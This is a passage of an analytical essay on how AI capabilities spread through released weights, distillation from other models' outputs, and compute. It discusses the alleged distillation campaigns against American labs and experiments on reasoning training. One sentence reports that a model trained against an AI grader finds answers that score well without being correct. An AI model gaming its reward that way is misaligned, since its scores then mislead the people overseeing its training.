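| Llama (Meta) | 44% in August 2024 | 11% |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 1% in January 2024 | 69% |

Mistral's share can be no larger than that of all European developers combined. Qwen also had the most downloads, with 942 million by March 2026 against Llama's 476 million.

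Hugging Face counted 151,448 models based on Qwen in its August 2026 report, as quoted by Constellation Research. That was 4.7 times the number based on Llama, which works out at about 32,000. Another 82,506 were based on Google's models. Developers were adding 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 in total, according to Fortune (2026), but evidently counts differently.

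Many of these derivatives hardly matter. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) cites the same August report's finding that 1.5% of the models and other projects on the site account for 99.2% of downloads. Lambert and Brand also found that spam had distorted the figures for June 2024, even after filtering. A tag shows only that somebody started from a given model, and the result may differ from the original just in tone.

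The counts are too low in another way, because they miss people who use a model without modifying it. DeepSeek's models have relatively few derivatives, yet in June 2025 V3 and R1 handled up to 75.6% of the text passing through the leading open models on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models. Businesses depend on open models too. According to Hugging Face's spring survey of the field (2026), every model then offered on Tinker, a fine-tuning service sold by Thinking Machines, had open weights.

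### Whether derivatives can pass the models they start from

The main objection to the case for weights is that a derivative rarely surpasses the model it started from, so a release lets more people use a capability without advancing the frontier, even if it leads to thousands of derivatives. Epoch AI makes a similar argument about developers with a tenth of their rivals' compute. They can invent new methods, copy the leaders' methods or train on the leaders' outputs, but only inventing new methods gives them a chance of overtaking the leaders. Cottier's estimate that the open weights of 2022 saved only about two weeks is also consistent with this objection.

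DeepSeek, for example, started with the weights of several smaller Qwen2.5 models and trained them on the outputs of R1. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, the trained Qwen model with 32 billion weights scored 62.1%, and the one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Although the smaller models did not match R1, Epoch AI estimates that this training gave them GPQA scores that would otherwise have taken several times as much pretraining compute.

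A developer with enough compute can go further and continue pretraining a released model. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) explains that Moonshot built the model by continuing to pretrain its earlier model, Kimi K2, on about 15 trillion tokens of text and images. DeepSeek used about as many tokens to pretrain V3. K2's weights were public, so another company could have attempted the same thing, but only if it could afford something close to a full pretraining run, which the typical user of free weights can't.

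Inkling comes closer to an answer, although it is an independent model and only part of its fine-tuning data came from Kimi. Thinking Machines published these scores in July 2026. It measured some itself, and others reported the rest.

| Test | Inkling | Kimi K2.5 (a teacher) | GLM 5.2 (open) | Claude Fable 5 (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (tasks at a command line) | 63.8% | 51.3% | 82.7% | 84.6% |
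| SWE-bench Pro (software repairs) | 54.3% | 50.7% | 62.1% | 80.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, text only | 29.7% | 29.4% | 40.1% | 53.3% |
| GPQA | 87.2% | 87.9% | 89.5% | 92.6% |

Inkling matched or passed Kimi K2.5 on most of the tests the company listed, and did best on tasks that involve using tools. So a student model can surpass its open teacher. Inkling remained well behind GLM 5.2, a newer open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and behind the best closed models. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling* reported that Artificial Analysis likewise ranked it as the strongest American open-weight model, behind the Chinese ones. The result fits Epoch AI's view that borrowed capability helps a developer catch up.

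Proponents also reply that the general frontier is the wrong test for most users, since a bank or a hospital wants a model that does its own work well. Thinking Machines chose to focus on customisation rather than on beating OpenAI and Anthropic on benchmarks, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). mtslive, in *Thinky's Twinky Inkling*, describes a June 2026 paper by Thinking Machines and the investment firm Bridgewater in which a fine-tuned open model outperformed closed frontier models at a tenth of the price. Thinking Machines sells fine-tuning, so it had an interest in the result, and success on one set of tasks doesn't establish a general lead. Still, a company with good private data could plausibly get more from a model it can modify than from a better model it can't modify.

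The objection therefore holds for the frontier but largely doesn't apply to the claim about access, where the case for released weights is stronger than the case for published methods or model outputs.

### What proponents conclude about release

People can agree that weights matter most and still disagree about whether developers should release them. RAND's 2024 report says the decision should depend on whether a model's risks justify controlling access to it. Nobody can reverse a release, so a developer who follows this advice has to judge the risks beforehand, including those from capabilities that others might add with later methods.

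Sequoia Capital also thinks released weights are important and wants more Western companies to release them. It worries that American businesses depend on Chinese models, and it cites a Reuters report that Chinese authorities have discussed restricting overseas access to advanced models. A download is only partly a lasting gain, because a business that has downloaded Qwen or Kimi can keep using that version without anyone's permission but will fall behind the frontier if the Chinese developers stop publishing new ones and nobody else releases comparable models.

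Sequoia also wants American companies to sell verified customers the right to train on the outputs of their closed models, perhaps with a delay and with limits on biological and cyber capabilities. That would spread capability without releasing any weights.

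## The case that model outputs matter most

A company that keeps its model's weights and methods secret usually still sells access to the model's outputs. Buyers can train their own models on those outputs, with or without permission, so the capability can spread anyway. Proponents of this view think others learn from the most capable models mainly through their outputs, because the developers of those models release neither weights nor full training methods.

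OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, is an early example of a model whose outputs other developers used as training data. OpenAI did not release its weights, recipe or raw reasoning traces. In November 2024, two months after OpenAI released a preview, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 of o1's answers, translating them with a smaller OpenAI model, and building 10,750 examples in two languages to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals as chip curbs bite*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes the case, drawing on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the appeal was being able to use one expensive query repeatedly. The Shanghai researchers also warned that developers who rely too much on distillation could end up waiting for other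 people's breakthroughs.

A capability can also spread beyond the first developer to train on a model's outputs. According to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, once one Chinese developer has trained on an American model's text, other Chinese developers can freely train on that developer's models. In this way, a closed model's outputs can help train an open model that anyone can download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) agrees that distillation can speed up the spread of advanced capabilities, even from closed models, but adds that it can't directly advance the state of the art because it needs an existing teacher model.

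### Four uses of a stronger model's outputs

In two of the four uses of distillation that CNAS lists, the student doesn't need to see any text written by the stronger teacher model. Most discussion of distillation assumes that the student imitates the teacher's answers.

One use of model outputs is as synthetic training data. Developers prompt a model to invent varied scenarios, tasks and actions, then train the next model on them. They often use their own models, but a stronger model from another company can write better material. The Straits Times reported that Alibaba's researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refining and scoring it before training smaller Qwen models on it.

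Reasoning traces are useful for training because they contain the steps as well as the result. A developer can add them to pretraining text or use them in supervised fine-tuning. This is why several American companies hide or summarise the traces, although some buyers have obtained the full versions anyway.

In data cleaning, the stronger model reads text the developer already has and removes duplicates, junk pages and subtle errors in worked solutions. Hiding reasoning traces does not prevent this. Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3 at the Allen Institute for AI and writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks most distillation is of this fairly harmless kind, in which a developer uses many tokens to get a few good ones.

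The stronger model can also grade another model's work during reinforcement learning. Software can check a sum, but no simple check can show whether an entire codebase still has every feature working after being moved to another programming language. CNAS argues that judging such work takes a very capable model. According to its paper on R1, however, DeepSeek avoided using models as graders for reasoning tasks, because a model in training tends to find answers that score well with the grader without being right. It did use graders for general helpfulness, and trained them on 66,000 pairs of answers that its own V3 model had compared.

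CNAS argues that the gains from these uses compound, so a developer who borrows outputs at every stage would gain more than the sum of the separate improvements. Better pretraining data gives a stronger base model. Fine-tuning on good traces then lets that model solve more of the problems in reinforcement learning, so it learns from harder examples, and its improved outputs can go into the next round of pretraining. The argument is plausible, but CNAS doesn't measure the compounding, and the gains could instead overlap if each use teaches the model the same things.

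### The campaigns that American companies and agencies allege

Most public evidence about the scale of distillation comes from parties with an interest in the matter. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to train their own. Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China, and it says the companies broke its terms of service and regional restrictions. It competes with all three, and it used the same post to argue for American controls on chip exports, claiming that the Chinese companies' progress depended in significant part on American models. Outsiders cannot inspect the records behind its figures.

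Lambert estimated the amount of text by assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, then compared the result with Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning set of about 20 billion tokens. The table applies his assumption to each company separately.

| Company | Exchanges alleged by Anthropic | Implied tokens | Multiple of Olmo 3's fine-tuning set |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1.5–3.8 billion | 0.1–0.2 |
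| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | 34–85 billion | 2–4 |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 130–325 billion | 7–16 |

Lambert thought the Moonshot and MiniMax totals could meaningfully improve a model's later training. He considered DeepSeek's negligible and probably the work of a small team unknown to much of the company. Moonshot and MiniMax allegedly wanted help with coding and with *agentic* tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps. DeepSeek's requests allegedly covered reasoning, grading and inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions.

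CNAS divides the total equally among the three companies and concludes that each share would exceed R1's fine-tuning data "by orders of magnitude". A third of Lambert's estimate is 50 to 133 billion tokens, which is 8 to 21 times the 6.4 billion CNAS gives for R1, or roughly one order of magnitude. Equal shares also badly misrepresent DeepSeek, whose own total was smaller than R1's fine-tuning data.

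Anthropic reported larger figures in September, when *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) named seven Chinese developers. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba and 23 million to Moonshot, and said Alibaba had used the transcripts to help train several versions of Qwen. It also counted 12.1 million exchanges from DeepSeek in 14 days of July, about 80 times the number it had reported in February, so Lambert's judgement that DeepSeek's use was negligible may no longer hold.

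At Lambert's rate, Alibaba's exchanges would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, a tenth to a quarter of the text DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. But the number of exchanges does not show how much text went into training. Anthropic says some of the DeepSeek and Moonshot traffic was requests from their own customers, which the companies passed to Claude and answered with its replies. It also says that in its own research, distillation gave significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. Anthropic published no results with that statement, though it is better placed than almost anyone to measure the effect.

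The same month, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI went further. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) of making distillation the core of their development strategy, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies inferred distillation's central role from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. That inference is weak, because the volume of text a company collects is a poor measure of how much its model improved.

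The advisory also has a problem with dates. The agencies say DeepSeek used the outputs of twelve American models to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, but at least eight of the twelve came out later, including Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5. The agencies date the distillation to between late 2024 and mid-2025, yet GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have meant the updated versions of V3 and R1 that DeepSeek released during 2025. Even so, most of the listed models came out too late to have helped train the original R1, the release that made DeepSeek famous.

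DeepSeek had answered an earlier accusation of this kind while *Nature* was reviewing its R1 paper. It told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that its base model had learned from web pages, which contain text written by other companies' models. Its answer does not show how much the base model gained from such text, and DeepSeek may not know.

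China rejected the agencies' accusations. An embassy spokesperson called them a deliberate attack on the progress of China's AI industry, Shepard (2026) reported in *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*. The six companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment. An American official cited by The Straits Times said that in talks in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property. In the same report, an American official called industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disputed this and said engineering, algorithms, data and model design mattered as well.

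Companies outside China also train on rivals' outputs. According to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*, OpenAI has noted that Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination to using OpenAI's outputs to train models at his company xAI.

Some researchers look for evidence by comparing the words and phrases that different models overuse. Epoch AI describes one such comparison, which suggests that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Google's. Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give this, and shared phrasing would show only that text passed between models, not what the student model learned from it.

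### How much compute distillation saves

The most useful estimate comes from Epoch AI, which asked whether a developer with a tenth of its rivals' compute can make up the difference. It compared the pretraining compute of models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs with the compute ordinarily needed to reach the same scores. Distillation reduced the compute needed several-fold on GPQA, as mentioned earlier, and by a factor of a hundred or more on MATH, a set of competition problems. Epoch AI saw the large difference between the two results as a reason not to rely on either.

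There is less evidence from broader sets of tests. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Its recipe combined distillation with many other improvements, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper bound on the token savings from distillation. OpenAI's "mini" models, distilled from its larger ones, probably have several times fewer weights, and human judges preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. Savings in tokens differ from savings in weights, and neither translates directly into compute savings. Epoch AI weakly concludes from this evidence that distillation can reduce compute several-fold while preserving a broad range of abilities.

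In terms of effective compute, suppose distillation makes a developer's training $k$ times as efficient and gives a better-equipped rival no benefit. A tenfold gap in compute then shrinks to

$$\frac{10}{k}$$

which is about 3.3 if $k$ is 3 and 2 if $k$ is 5. The assumption of no benefit to the rival matters here. Published methods help rich and poor developers alike, so they tend to leave the ratio between them unchanged. Distillation mostly helps whoever is behind, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from. This is the best argument for ranking outputs above methods as a means of catching up. Epoch AI found distillation the most compelling of the ways it considered for developers with little compute to keep up, though it doubted that distillation could close a tenfold gap.

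The saving also depends on the size of the student. Epoch AI collected the scores of R1 and of the Qwen2.5 models that DeepSeek trained on its outputs:

| Model | Weights used per token | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
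| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Scores on MATH hold up well as the student shrinks, but scores on the harder AIME problems fall by more than half. Alibaba pretrained each student separately, so they also began with different abilities. The table therefore shows how much of R1's ability each student could reproduce, but measuring how much distillation added would require the students' earlier scores. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range of capabilities.

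For this training, DeepSeek used a modest amount of text, 800,000 examples of about 5,000 tokens each. Epoch AI puts the total at roughly 4 billion tokens, although CNAS cites Epoch AI for a figure of 6.4 billion. At RAND's estimate of half a cent or less per thousand tokens, a developer could generate 4 billion tokens for $20,000 or less. Epoch AI classes the training as distillation in the strict sense, which uses the teacher's probabilities. But a set of written examples suggests ordinary fine-tuning on text, which a customer of a closed model could also do if the seller let them see the reasoning.

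Epoch AI adds that distilled models may do well on particular benchmarks and worse elsewhere. OpenAI's mini models, for example, often do poorly on questions that require recalling many facts. Leading companies could also reserve their best models for themselves or selected customers, leaving everyone else with weaker models to distill from.

### Small experiments with and without a teacher's text

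Researchers can test distillation directly by training a small student model on a teacher's text and comparing it with a student that saw less of that text or none. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), a Llama model with 3 billion weights learned from the traces of three commercial models, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. *DistillGuard* (2026) tested an already fine-tuned Qwen model with 7 billion weights, using a somewhat larger and newer Qwen model as the teacher. The tests were GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and MATH.

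| Study and test | Student before | After training on answers without working | After training on the teacher's working |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Distillation Game*, GSM8K | 0.8% | 3.4% | 52–55% |
| *The Distillation Game*, MATH | 1.0% | 11.3% | 12–16% |
| *DistillGuard*, MATH | 68.4% | 31.4% | 67.8% |

The Llama student gained a lot on arithmetic and little on harder mathematics. It started at under 1% on school problems, which suggests that it mostly failed to answer in the expected form, so part of the gain may have come from learning to lay out a solution. The Qwen student, which could already reason, gained nothing on MATH from its teacher's working. Its coding score fell from 94.5% to 91.5%, while its conversation score rose slightly. When the researchers removed the working and kept only the answers, the student lost more than half of its mathematical ability.

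Gains thus seem to depend on how far the teacher is ahead of the student in the particular skill. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) has results consistent with this. Most of its distilled students beat their starting scores, but on some tasks at least one did worse, and on those tasks a stronger teacher did not reliably help. These models are hundreds of times smaller than those in the alleged campaigns, and their teachers' text covered a narrow range of problems, so the sizes of the gains may not carry over.

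The pattern would explain why developers in 2026 concentrated on agentic tasks. Lambert wrote in February that Claude was a more valuable teacher than before because no other model matched its skill at such tasks. He expected this advantage to fade within months, as it had in mathematics, where developers can now choose among many good teachers. Released weights also reduce the advantage, because a developer who can generate text from a strong open model needs a closed one only for what the open model does worse.

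Showing customers only a summary of a model's reasoning reduces what a student model can learn from it but does not eliminate that learning. In *The Distillation Game*, students trained on summaries of the traces did worse than those trained on full traces but still improved noticeably, while students trained on answers alone generally learned less.

### Why reinforcement learning limits what outputs can do

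The main objection to the case for outputs is that they give a model a good starting point, but the large gains in reasoning come later, from the model's own attempts at problems. Lambert stresses that generating these attempts takes most of the compute in reinforcement learning, and that another model cannot generate them. A developer that has bought all the outputs it wants still has to pay for this compute.

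The training rule for R1 shows why both the starting point and the model's own attempts matter. For every question, the model writes a group of 16 answers. Each answer $i$ receives a reward $r_i$, which training converts into an advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If all 16 answers are wrong, they all earn the same reward, no answer stands out, and the model learns nothing from the question. (This leaves aside a small reward for laying out the answer correctly.) If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of the 16 is right is

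$$1 - (1 - p)^{16}$$

A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries has a 1.6% chance of solving it at least once in 16 tries. If fine-tuning on a stronger model's traces raised its success rate to 5%, that chance would rise to 56%, and reinforcement learning could then improve the model further. This is the mechanism behind CNAS's claim that borrowed text improves the later stages of training. A model that already solves a fair share of the problems gains less from a better start.

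DeepSeek's paper on R1 describes R1-Zero, a version trained with reinforcement learning straight after pretraining, without imitating worked examples. Its score on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, close to the finished R1's 79.8%. R1-Zero's outputs mixed languages and were hard to read, which is partly why DeepSeek added worked examples when training R1. But the result shows that a developer with a strong base model and automatically checkable problems can train a model to reason without another model's traces. However, DeepSeek told the reviewers that the base model, V3, had already been pretrained on web text that included other models' outputs.

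Proponents can answer that a stronger model can also contribute to reinforcement learning by writing problems and grading attempts that no automatic check covers. Anthropic says some distillers wanted tens of thousands of new tasks for the student to attempt. Lambert's objection to copied traces does not apply to these uses. They matter most for agentic work, where good tasks and reliable checks are scarce. Epoch AI nevertheless expects developers with little compute to need their own training environments and large-scale reinforcement learning, whatever they borrow.

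### A reasoning model trained without other companies' traces

Microsoft provided a further test in June 2026 with MAI-Thinking-1, a mixture-of-experts model with about a trillion weights, 35 billion of them active for each token. Microsoft AI (2026) reports that it trained the model from scratch without distilling any third party's model. It first used reinforcement learning to train three specialist models, one for science and mathematics, one for coding and tool use, and one mainly for helpfulness and safety. According to *microsoft strikes out on its own*, these models wrote their own reasoning and were rewarded for correct solutions, code that passed its tests and sound judgement. Microsoft then distilled the three into one model by fine-tuning and finished with another round of reinforcement learning.

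Microsoft reports that the model scored 97.0% on the 2025 AIME problems and 52.8% on SWE-bench Pro, the software repair test. Its SWE-bench Pro score falls between those of Kimi K2.5 and Inkling, a model that learned from Kimi's text. The companies did not all test under the same conditions, and the models differ in many other ways, but the similar scores are still some evidence against the idea that a developer needs another company's traces to reach this level.

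Microsoft's claim is narrower than it sounds, because the company used distillation among its own models and synthetic environments in the later stages of training, as Bouchard notes in *What Did Microsoft's MAI Model Actually Train On?* Microsoft also says it kept text written by language models out of its pretraining data. Some probably got through, since the internet contains a lot of such text and Microsoft would have had to recognise it to remove it.

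The case is also weak evidence about speed. Microsoft AI argues in *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* that models should learn capabilities rather than inherit them, because a model that imitates a teacher is tied to the teacher's design choices and adapts poorly to new situations. It concedes in the same passage that inherited capabilities are faster to acquire. Microsoft has enough compute to take the slower route. A company with a tenth of that compute might reach the same level much later, or not at all, without other models' outputs. In the notation used earlier for contributions, Microsoft has shown that $T(R)$ is finite without those outputs, but nobody knows how much smaller it would have been with them.

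### The experiment nobody outside can run

CNAS responds to doubts about the value of distillation by arguing that the accused firms are well funded, technically able and fiercely competitive, so it would be "a remarkable strategic error" for them to run these campaigns without a benefit. It notes that some Chinese engineers and researchers have talked as though their industry depends on distillation, including Wang Xiang of Fudan University, who urged companies to stop relying on shortcuts. It also cites gains that Epoch AI measured on particular benchmarks. Finally, China has fewer firms that supply expert-written training data than the United States does, which CNAS says suggests that Chinese developers get such data from American models.

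Companies often persist with things because they work, but persistence shows only that the benefit exceeds the cost, and the benefit of something cheap can be small. At RAND's half a cent per thousand tokens, the text attributed to MiniMax in February would have cost at most about $1.6 million to generate, so even a minor improvement would justify it for a company training large models. The argument has more force for Alibaba, because the same calculation gives $7.6 million to $19 million for its alleged exchanges, more than the $5.6 million DeepSeek quoted for V3's final training run. RAND's figure is for the cost of running a model, and the companies may have paid more or less.

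The shortage of data suppliers is ambiguous evidence too. If outputs from American models are a cheaper substitute for expert-written examples, Chinese developers have had little reason to build up that industry, and they might do so quickly if they lost access to those outputs.

CNAS accepts that none of this measures the effect. A direct measurement would require training the same Chinese model twice under identical conditions, once with the distilled data and once without, and comparing the results. CNAS says outsiders can't get any of the three things this would take: the developer's base model, its private training data and the distilled text, which is scattered across several American companies' systems. Even with all three, the training would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and Epoch AI projects costs above $1 billion by 2027.

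CNAS also concludes that benchmark results alone can't show whether Chinese companies trained on American models' outputs. Chinese models come closer to American ones on tests such as SWE-bench Verified than on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI. That could be because coding and science skills are easier to extract from another model's text, or because Chinese companies put their limited compute into skills that customers pay for.

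CNAS proposes controlled experiments at several smaller scales and closer study of what Chinese developers say to one another. The experiments would be more valuable, particularly if they started with a student model that could already reason and measured what a clearly stronger teacher model added after a full round of reinforcement learning. The small studies so far stop after fine-tuning, so they cannot show whether the initial advantage lasts. Anthropic says it has done its own research and could publish the comparison. Any such result would be a difference in scores. Converting it into months of progress would also require estimating how quickly the student's developer could have closed the gap alone.

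## The case that compute and know-how set the pace

Turning a paper, a set of weights or a stock of model outputs into a new frontier model takes chips and engineers who can keep a large training run working. Some researchers therefore doubt that any part of a release is the main cause of diffusion. They argue that developers can't reach the frontier without enough compute and skill, whatever a rival releases, and that those who have both will find another way if a rival withholds one part.

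Resellers have reopened access to Claude's outputs in China, where Anthropic does not sell Claude commercially. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes how they register accounts in bulk, supply foreign phone numbers, forge identity documents and sometimes recruit people in low-income countries to pass identity checks in person. They then use relay servers to hide where the requests come from. Chinese customers pay as much as 70–90% below the official price, partly because some resellers also sell conversation logs to model developers. Uren expects this market to adjust to any American restriction short of an outright ban.

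The resellers only restore access to outputs. The argument also requires that developers can substitute one part of a release for another, and that all the parts together help them too little to make up for a shortage of chips.

### Competing with a tenth of the compute

In April 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI examined whether developers with about a tenth of the leaders' compute can keep up. In 2025, for example, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Developers with less compute can invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods or train on the leaders' outputs. Ho considered whether each of these helps them much more than the leaders, because a technique that makes both twice as efficient leaves a tenfold gap unchanged.

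Ho thinks that invention, if it favours either side, favours the companies with more compute. Developers need compute to test whether an idea works at scale, and some ideas, such as the transformer, save more in larger runs. Richer companies can also pay more for talent. Ho puts junior researchers' pay at about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. He notes that modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google. Still, a shortage of chips encourages invention, and a company with small training runs loses less when a risky idea fails. DeepSeek devised a new form of attention and the reinforcement-learning algorithm it later used for R1.

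Copying can happen through gossip, staff who change jobs, or reconstruction from public hints. One of Ho's examples is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team that knew only its broad design built a rival, RoseTTAFold, within seven months, and published it in July 2021 on the same day as DeepMind's full paper. Reading from a chart, Ho put RoseTTAFold's score at 80.3% and AlphaFold 2's at 90.2%, and estimated that the academics used about half as much compute.

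Ho doubts that copying can close a tenfold gap. Even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a training run, and the leaders would keep improving in the meantime. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more compute on experiments than on final runs, so copying has not removed their need for research. The leaders copy too, by reading academic papers, studying open models, and hiring from universities and smaller companies, though they also lose people to them. Ho also looked at economists' work on how firms benefit from one another's research. In one paper, a 10% rise in research spending by firms with similar technology was associated with a 2–3% rise in a firm's own market value. He grants that this isn't directly comparable, but it is far from a tenfold effect.

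Training on a stronger model's outputs favours the follower, and Ho guesses that it narrows the gap several-fold. But he concludes that invention, copying and borrowed outputs together probably don't make up for having a tenth of the compute. He says his evidence is limited and that another breakthrough as large as reasoning models could change that conclusion.

His conclusion is about keeping level with the leaders, and matching what they had six months ago is much easier. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150.0 on Epoch AI's general capability index, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from late January 2026, scores 148.2. Epoch AI estimates that training took $6.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP for GPT-5 and $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP for Kimi K2.5, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. If both estimates are right, Moonshot came close to GPT-5 in under six months with about an eleventh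 of the compute. By then OpenAI had released GPT-5.2, which scores 153.7.

### What held back developers of GPT-3-like models

Cottier's case studies for Rethink Priorities support the same conclusion for an earlier period. He judged access to compute to be the main obstacle to building a GPT-3-like model, followed by machine-learning and engineering expertise. He estimated that compute cost 16 times as much as salaries in an average project, with a 90% interval of 3 to 81. Compute cost about 31 times as much as collecting the raw text for GPT-3's training set. The salary figure excludes the cost of finding people with enough skill, so it understates how much expertise mattered.

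According to Cottier, Google and DeepMind had mainly lacked confidence that scaling up would be worthwhile. After GPT-3 gave them that confidence, they built Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM. Nine GPT-3-like models appeared before Meta offered researchers the weights of OPT-175B. None of the nine had widely accessible weights, and their developers built them without anyone else's weights.

These findings give less support to the claim that methods hardly matter. Cottier explained that insights had not been a bottleneck partly because most of them became public. A study of years in which companies published freely can't show how developers would have managed without the papers. He also described a "diffusion cascade", in which the datasets, smaller models, software and training details that various developers publish make it easier for others to build something like a closed model. He expected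 control over insights to matter more than it did in 2022 if compute became affordable while models stayed closed.

### o1 and the models that followed it

OpenAI's o1 allows a test in a more secretive period. In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (12 September 2024), OpenAI explained that large-scale reinforcement learning had taught the model to use a reasoning trace productively, and that o1 improved steadily with more of this training and more time to think. The company did not disclose the algorithm, the data or how training scored the model's attempts, and it released no weights. Users saw only a summary of each trace. OpenAI's stated reasons for hiding the full text included competitive advantage, user experience and the wish to monitor reasoning that had not been trained to please readers.

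Others nevertheless released reasoning models or relevant methods within months.

| Date | Release | Developer | What became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | o1-preview | OpenAI | Test scores, an outline of the approach, summaries of traces |
| November 2024 | Tülu 3 | Allen Institute for AI | Weights, data, code and recipe |
| November 2024 | QwQ (preview) | Alibaba | Weights and visible traces |
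| January 2025 | Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot AI | A paper on the method |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | Weights, a paper on the method and visible traces |

In the scores that the companies reported for their own models, R1 did better than o1 on competition mathematics and slightly worse than o1-preview on graduate-level science.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
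| AIME 2024 | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% | 79.8% |
| MATH | 60.3% | 85.5% | 94.8% | 97.3% |
| GPQA | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% | 71.5% |

DeepSeek probably trained R1 with less compute than OpenAI used for o1. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for o1's training is $4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, ten times its estimate for R1.

Researchers outside these companies were working on a similar method at the same time. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced and named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, applying it to mathematics problems and precise instructions as a last stage after fine-tuning and preference tuning. When the team later applied the whole recipe to the 405-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, this stage raised its MATH score from 59.9% to 67.3%, but its average over nine tests by only one point, to 80.0%. OpenAI had reported 94.8% on MATH for o1, so a published account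 of verifiable rewards was not enough to reproduce o1's performance. Lambert and colleagues used the method to improve particular skills, whereas OpenAI attributed o1's gains to large-scale reinforcement learning.

Tülu 3 also depended partly on other people's releases. It appeared two months after o1's announcement, and its developers drew on partial details of companies' closed methods as well as academic research and their own ideas. But they had few published recipes to copy. Lambert and colleagues noted that on 20 November 2024 no model in the top 50 of Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, came with its post-training data. The developers also needed Meta's base models, and their non-profit institute could develop the method in the open because Meta had already paid for the pretraining.

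### Whether o1's outputs leaked

If the followers learned to reason from text that o1 wrote, the case shows that outputs spread capability, and it doesn't show that developers can catch up without using any part of a release. OpenAI included several of o1-preview's full reasoning traces as examples in its announcement and trained the model to repeat useful ideas from a trace in its answer. By November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University had trained a Qwen model on data built from about 5,000 of o1's answers.

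Whether R1 was trained on the outputs of American models remains in dispute. DeepSeek told *Nature*'s reviewers that R1 had not copied OpenAI's reasoning examples, and most of the models on the American agencies' list came out too late to have helped train it. Uren recounts that in February 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all said Chinese companies were running coordinated campaigns to harvest their technology, but those accusations do not establish what happened in the autumn of 2024. Outsiders cannot inspect the training data of R1, QwQ or Kimi k1.5.

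Customers could see only answers and summaries, which taught a student model less than full traces did in the small distillation experiments. A large leak of this text could have given a follower a better start, but the follower would still have had to work out the reinforcement learning and pay for it.

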